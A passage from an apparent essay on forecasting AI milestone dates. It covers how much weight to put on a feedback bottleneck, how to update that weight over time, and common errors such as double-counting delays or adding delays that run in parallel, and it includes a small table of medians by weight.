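| 0.5 | 25% | 38% | 69% | 2038 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 15% | 58% | 2040 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2041 |

The median moves unevenly with the weight. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 delays the median by five years, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 delays the median by only two. Most of the probability lies around either 2031 or 2041, and at a weight of 0.5 the median falls between them. Averaging the two medians would give 2036, two years too early. Anyone who publishes such a forecast should give the chances for several years as well as the median.

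Past predictions give some support to both cases, but they cannot show whether 0.2 or 0.8 is right for farm management. The weight should also depend on the event. The same forecaster might use 0.1 for the automated coder, because programmers can test code within minutes, and 0.7 for a milestone that includes every occupation.

She can also be unsure how long the delay would be. If she gives a 50 percent chance to no delay, 25 percent to five years and 25 percent to ten, her median is about 2036, two years earlier than if she split the probability evenly between no delay and a ten-year delay.

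She should update her weight on the bottleneck being real as time passes. If she starts with 0.5 and AI has not reached the milestone by 2031, the weight rises to about 0.67, because she considered this outcome certain if the bottleneck was real and 50 percent likely if it wasn't. She should raise it by less if something else, such as a long pause in AI training, explains the delay. The failure rates on test farms would be more informative than the date, since they could show after two or three harvests whether each round halves the failures.

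### Errors in adding the delay

The easiest mistake is to add a delay that the trend already includes. A forecaster who extrapolates coding uplift is using data from engineers who already deal with agents that work badly without clear feedback. She should add time only if she expects this problem to slow progress more in the future than it did in the past. A trend in test scores may not include the delay, because the tests usually supply the feedback that real work lacks.

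A forecast can also count the same delay twice through different settings. Lifland's higher target for METR's tests, which is partly meant to account for poor feedback, adds about 19 months. His separate feedback gap adds six months. He used the two adjustments in different methods, so he did not count the delay twice, but someone who combined them would add 25 months. The AI Futures Model allows both a longer required time horizon and an extra gap, so its users have to check that they are not using both for the same problem.

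Another mistake is to add delays that can run at the same time. Suppose a system needs ten years to learn farm management and six to learn hotel management. A developer can work on both at once, so the delay is ten years, not sixteen. Suppose a regulator also needs four years of results before it approves the farming system. If it can use the first four harvests, it adds nothing to the ten years. If it accepts only results from the finished system, the four years can't begin until the ten are over, and the farmer has to wait fourteen.

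A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by treating delays as independent when they are correlated. Short delays will then tend to offset long ones in her simulation, and she will underestimate the chance of a very long total. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the sizes of their gaps were correlated, because a system that does poorly at one kind of coding will probably do poorly at others.

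A forecaster can be right that a bottleneck exists today but wrong to treat it as certain. With a weight of 1, the farming forecast gives no chance of success by 2035. Lowering the weight to 0.8 moves the median by less than a year but raises that chance to 15 percent, which could change how a government or an agricultural college prepares.
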